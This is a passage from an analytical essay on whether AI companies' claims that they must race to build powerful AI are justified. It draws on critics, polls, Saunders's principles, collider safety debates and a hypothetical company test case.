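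The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, attacked a version of Anthropic's argument. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had proposed an "entente", in which democracies would together gain a decisive lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined them. Tegmark called this a delusion because it assumes that the democracies could control what they built. If they reached superintelligence before learning how to control it, neither side would win. He thinks that the United States and China would each have a selfish reason to forbid uncontrollable AI at home, and could still compete over useful tools that people do control. Häggström similarly says that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world.

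Tegmark's argument is convincing if control is as far off as he thinks. Amodei believes that developers can make AI safe, and someone who agrees with him will worry much more about which government gets it first. Neither can prove his estimate. But if Amodei is wrong, AI might kill people in every country, including those that never joined the race, whereas an error by Tegmark might leave them under an authoritarian power. That would be terrible too, and Amodei is right not to dismiss it.

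Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI is morally impermissible when the builders can't give good assurance that it won't kill everyone. He thinks they must show before release that the risk is small. In his view, "if we don't do it, someone else will" explains the companies' conduct but doesn't excuse it, and he compares them to players who always cheat in a game that everyone would win by cooperating. Even if one company's refusal would change nothing, the companies are in a better position than anyone to propose that they all stop cheating together, and two of them began proposing this in September.

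### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper article that reproduces his statement at length, he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

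Coxon argued that a company should be extraordinarily certain that no better course exists before it joins the race in the hope of solving alignment along the way, and that a private company should not be making that decision at all. He thought better courses did exist, because the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more feasible. Preventing a global race, he thought, might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

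Like Rotblat, Coxon gave up something by leaving. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which makes him more believable but his evidence less dramatic. He worried about where the pressure would lead, and thought people in the industry used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify continuing.

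Stanciuc calls the situation a trap in which everyone believes in the risk and nobody can stop alone. That describes how it feels from inside, but people in a trap would also look for a way out. In January Amodei thought there was hardly any way out. By the end of September both he and Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and OpenAI had paused training its best models. An agreement may still fail, but the companies can no longer say that nobody else would consider one.

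### Marketing, or a bid to shut out rivals

Other critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Some argue that warning that a product could end the world is a way to advertise its power. Coxon, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt" and added that executives often express more fear in private than they do to the press. He had little reason to advertise a company he was leaving. But a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Companies are either knowingly exposing everyone to the risk, if they believe their own estimates, or misleading people about the main reason they give for building AI.

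Another complaint is that the companies want regulation to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said after the November essay that regulation suited to firms that can afford large legal teams would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would watch the officials with the power to switch AI off. Freedom Bunker took its title from his verdict, "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

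His second question is a good one, because a regulator that can block any model would need courts and legislators to keep it in check. The first complaint is only partly right. Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies but could still make it expensive for a small company to become a large one. He also opposes two things a company seeking protection would likely want. He says federal law should not stop states from passing stricter rules, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable if its carelessness harms someone. Anyone who suspects that a rule protects the leading companies can ask who would have to pay for it and whether a newcomer could comply, and the answers don't depend on Amodei's motives.

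People who want more than pacing make the opposite criticism. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice," Casar wrote. "Laws are better." The companies at least agree with him that voluntary promises are not enough. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set standards together while they wait for legislation, because laws take time.

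### What the public wants

Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use AI. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Altman's principles call for democratic decisions about AI. The companies have therefore accepted that the public's opinion matters, and pollsters have asked for it:

- In January 2025 YouGov questioned about 2,300 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 60% would support outlawing AI "smarter than" humans, and 87% would require developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.
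- In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.
- In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant slower development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. The first option won by 80% to 9%.

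Häggström takes polls like these as a sign that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race. But two of the three sponsors campaign for restrictions, and the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe with people who would never accept it. Many respondents had probably thought about the subject for only a few minutes, and all three polls came before the events of 2026. Gallup's result is hard to attribute to its sponsor, though, because its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, and the question mentioned the disadvantage of slowing down.

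None of these questions tests public support for the companies' argument. A pollster would have to ask what risk people would accept from an American company if they thought a Chinese one would otherwise build the technology first. Gallup came closest by also asking about international competition, and most of the same Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. They seem to want both safety rules and a lead over other countries, which is roughly what Amodei wants, and they know no better than he does how long that lead would last if the United States slowed down.

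## Tests for judging a necessity claim

People who work for AI companies have to judge their employer's necessity claim from the inside, as Saunders did during three years at OpenAI. The first draft of the company's rules on dangerous capabilities left open whether it would release a system at the "Critical" level, one that could endanger all of humanity. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether they might sometimes want to. Several employees objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a system until it had reduced the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders later resigned.

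In 2024 he published eight principles for people in a race to build something dangerous:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at least involve people with no conflict of interest.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
3. Write down what would make you leave the race, and how you would do it.
4. Keep your information about the rival accurate and up to date.
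5. Weigh how much worse it would be for the rival to win against the dangers of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, even if they seem unlikely to work.
7. Do not give power to people or organisations that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer follow your own principles. The safest thing to do then is usually to leave.

He preferred rules to case-by-case judgment because he wanted guidance that would still work if he was biased, misinformed or deliberately misled.

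An AI developer could leave the race without closing, by working to make its existing models reliable instead of making its models more capable. Other proposed alternatives include negotiating, attracting the rival's scientists, competing over safety and sabotage, the last only by governments and only against a reckless party. Sabotage is a strange item to include because it is itself a dangerous unilateral act and can make a rival work harder, as Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did.

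### How strong the evidence has to be

Saunders ranks a mathematical proof that harm is impossible as the strongest evidence of safety, though he thinks nobody can produce one for AI. A theory that allows precise estimates of risk, as in nuclear physics, ranks second, followed by an argument for safety that scientists broadly accept and that tests support. Extensive tests that tried and failed to make the system behave dangerously rank below these. If a system has behaved dangerously, he wants its developers to understand why and to fix every similar problem. When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptable to stop only the behaviour they happened to find.

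Arguments in which independent reviewers have found serious holes rank near the bottom. Arguments that no independent reviewer has seen rank below those, because people can allow for holes they know about. "Vibes", where people have used the system a little and feel that it is probably safe, rank last.

Saunders also wanted the benefits to far outweigh the downsides. He wrote that benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides would not be enough, but ten times might be. A reader of his essay replied that a tenfold margin would severely hamper even responsible actors. If impartial experts estimated that an American government project had an 8% chance of losing control of its AI, and that a Chinese project taking almost no precautions had a 50% chance, the American project would be about six times safer. A tenfold margin would therefore stop the American project and leave the Chinese one to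 go ahead.

Saunders dropped the tenfold figure and suggested requiring a 95% chance that going ahead does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. This is more workable, but it ignores how much harm could occur in the other 5% of cases. A plan with a 95% chance of lowering the risk of disaster by one percentage point and a 5% chance of raising it by 30 points would pass, even though it raises the risk by about half a point on average. Another reader proposed asking how many people without a conflict of interest have thought carefully about the decision, how varied they are and how much they agree, and an actor can't produce that agreement by adjusting its own figures.

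Readers also doubted the principle of broad authority. One argued that organisations that answer to the whole public tend to manage their image instead of telling the truth. Saunders admitted he had become less optimistic about the principle, but still thought an actor should be trying to answer to more people. Another reader preferred that companies publish what their systems can do and how they decide a model is safe. Publication seems a reasonable minimum, though it does not give anyone the power to refuse.

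### When the risk estimate may be wrong

A wide margin is a rough way of allowing for mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more exact method for very small risks. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The total risk is then:

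P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure the experts give. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed.

Suppose experts put a risk at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

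A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate for experts' work. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. Nuclear weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

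The method hardly changes an estimate of 10%, so it matters most when an actor calls its plan practically safe. It also lowers estimates close to certainty. For example, an actor may be 99.9% sure that disaster will follow unless it acts. If there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be only 30%, the overall risk falls to about 93%.

Ord and colleagues answer the objection that, by this reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil, since any argument that pencils are harmless might be flawed. They reply that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They accept that their own argument might also be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that we should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion, the total risk would still be about one in ten million.

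The chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are both guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. People who have to choose must often use experts' rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice.

### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem with colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how, in 1999, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island was about to start up, some people feared that it might create a black hole. Others feared a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might turn the whole Earth into more of itself. The physicists had an interest in the experiment and were judging a tiny risk to everyone, although they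 were not making a necessity claim, since no disaster would follow if the collider stayed off.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, each unlikely. They also pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

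The Moon's survival sets an upper limit on the risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how the reviewers had described this limit. On their most cautious assumptions, it was about 1 in 10,000, and they first said this left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the remark and refined the calculation, but the new limit still allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. They also declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

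A second group of physicists calculated a limit of 1 in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths, and called it safe. Kent replied that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He accepted that these were upper limits and that the true risk was zero if current physics was right, but he objected to the reassurance people drew from the limits. He believed the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the reviewers' first version, and he knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again after the reviewers changed it.

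In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in arguments that infer safety from the Earth's survival. Nobody can live on a destroyed planet, so all observers will find that their own planet has survived, however often others are destroyed. Their paper, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, offered a correction based on how late the Earth formed. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction contained "a fundamental error" of its own. Whoever is right, at least one expert argument about the risk of destroying the Earth was badly wrong.

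The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised the same fears in 2008. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. But anything those collisions created would be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, while a black hole made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. They therefore gave several arguments:

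- Any tiny black hole should decay almost at once.
- If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has come to no harm.
- If it was somehow both stable and uncharged, similar ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach because each argument offers protection if an earlier one fails, but they still wanted more analysis. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This standard seems too demanding, because a mistake in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Even if physicists had made an error about dense stars, a black hole that could swallow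 the Earth would still be extremely unlikely.

Their criticism applies better to claims of extreme precision. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five LHC reviewers, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that such a number means little when the chance that it is wrong is much larger.

Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which was building the LHC and whose management had commissioned the review. They would have died with everyone else if they were wrong, so they had a strong reason to want the right answer, but they also wanted the collider to run. Kent recommended that people agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and that experts with no stake in it join the debate.

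### Seven tests for an outsider

An outsider can apply Kent's two recommendations to any necessity claim. The table adds five more tests, several of which follow from Saunders's principles.

| Test | What a pass looks like | How an actor can fake it | When it is impractical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop conditions named in advance | The actor publishes a fact that would make it stop, and someone else checks for it | It names a fact only it can observe, or changes the condition when it gets close | A rival could exploit the published condition |
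| Current evidence on the rival | The actor has recent, specific information and keeps updating it | It repeats old reports or assumes the rival can do whatever it can | The sources are secret |
| Third options actually tried | The actor made an offer the rival could accept, and can show the reply | It makes an offer the rival is sure to refuse | Disaster would come before a reply |
| Judges with nothing to gain | Outsiders see all the evidence and can block the plan or object publicly | It picks friendly reviewers or hides the worst evidence | The decision has to be made within hours |
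| The same argument accepted from a rival | The actor states a rule that would also let a rival go ahead | It adds a condition that only it can meet | Almost never, because it takes only thought |
| A say or compensation for exposed people | Their representatives can change the plan, or the actor has set money aside for them | It consults them after deciding or promises money it does not have | The danger is worldwide, or there is no time to ask |
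| Steps that can be reversed | The actor starts small and checks the results before going further | It can stop its own work but cannot undo the effects | The plan works only if done all at once |

AI companies have shown how a stop condition can lose its force. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing systems shifted, but he did not say what evidence would show this. In *ryan_greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for loosening a security requirement about a week before it announced that the protections were in place. After the change, Anthropic no longer had to guard against theft by employees with any access to the systems that handle its models. Anthropic called the change minor, but outsiders did not know how many employees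 had such access. An actor may have good reasons to change a condition, but it should explain them before it is close to failing that condition.

Evidence that a rival is close behind does not show that it is about to overtake. Saunders notes that the rival may have kept up mainly by copying the leader. Fear of the rival is also a reason to negotiate, because cooperation can also keep an adversary from dominating, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. An actor that refuses to discuss an agreement because its rival is dangerous overlooks this reason.

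Disinterested judges may be hard to find, because most people who understand a technology work with it. Saunders thinks that even people who have spent years making a project safe struggle to judge its dangers. Insiders could instead explain the evidence and let outsiders decide. The outsiders would need the kind of access that AI companies have begun to give embedded evaluators, but also the freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

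Whether a step is reversible depends on its effects. A company can delete a model it has trained, but it cannot recall the copies once thousands of people have downloaded it. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei to provide an early check on the model behind their strangelet argument. That is a sensible way to begin, but it would not help if one of those first collisions were dangerous.

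Secrecy makes several of these tests harder but rarely impossible. A government can show its evidence to legislators with security clearance, and rivals can negotiate in private. Saunders thinks an actor that fears leaks should be able to name a specific threat. He also suggests asking people in advance about several hypothetical situations, so the actor can learn what they would accept without revealing which situation it expects.

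Urgency is a better excuse when the actor could not have foreseen the emergency. A captain caught in a storm may tie up at a stranger's dock without asking, but he has time to ask before staying for a month. An actor with no time to consult anyone should do only what cannot wait, then let others judge the rest of the plan.

### Applying the tests to a company

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield wants to train a system that can do AI research by itself. Its leaders sincerely believe that a careless rival, Brack, will otherwise build one first.

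| Test | What Larkfield has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop conditions | Promised to stop if Brack falls more than a year behind, with an auditor checking every three months | Pass on paper |
| Evidence on the rival | Relied on a report about Brack that is 14 months old | Fail |
| Third options | Proposed that both companies wait, but refused when Brack asked for inspectors at both | Fail |
| Judges with nothing to gain | Gave three outside scientists full access and let them publish their findings | Pass |
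| Same argument from a rival | Said that Brack could never use this argument, whatever its safeguards | Fail |
| Exposed people | Obtained its own government's approval and $2 billion of insurance | Partial pass |
| Reversible steps | Planned to train the system on isolated computers, then put it straight to work on its successor | Partial pass |

The failures affect one another. Larkfield has a clear stop condition, but its auditor cannot tell from a 14-month-old report whether Brack has fallen behind.

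Larkfield estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would lose control of the system and a 10% chance that Brack would. The outside scientists think there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's safety argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 20%. Larkfield's total risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2%. This is about 200 times its own estimate, but a fifth of its estimate for Brack.

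If Larkfield's success made Brack give up, going ahead would cut the danger from 10% to 2%. If both companies carried on and their risks were independent, the danger would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%, compared with 10% if Larkfield stayed out. Larkfield expects Brack to lose its customers, but has no recent evidence that this would happen or that Brack would then stop.

Larkfield is not justified in starting now, even if its safety work is better than Brack's. Its most serious failure is refusing the inspectors. Brack had named terms on which it might wait, and Larkfield turned them down to protect its trade secrets. The small insurance policy is a less serious failure, because no company could insure the whole world.

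Larkfield should accept the inspectors and find out how far Brack has got. Meanwhile it can keep testing its existing models, which it can stop doing at any time. Its claim of necessity would be much stronger if Brack then turned the inspectors away, new evidence showed that Brack was within months of finishing, and Larkfield had good reason to think its success would make Brack stop. The outside scientists could then reasonably support training the system on isolated computers. Larkfield should still not let the system work on its successor until other governments have also had a say, because the company might be unable to undo that step and people in every country would bear the risk.
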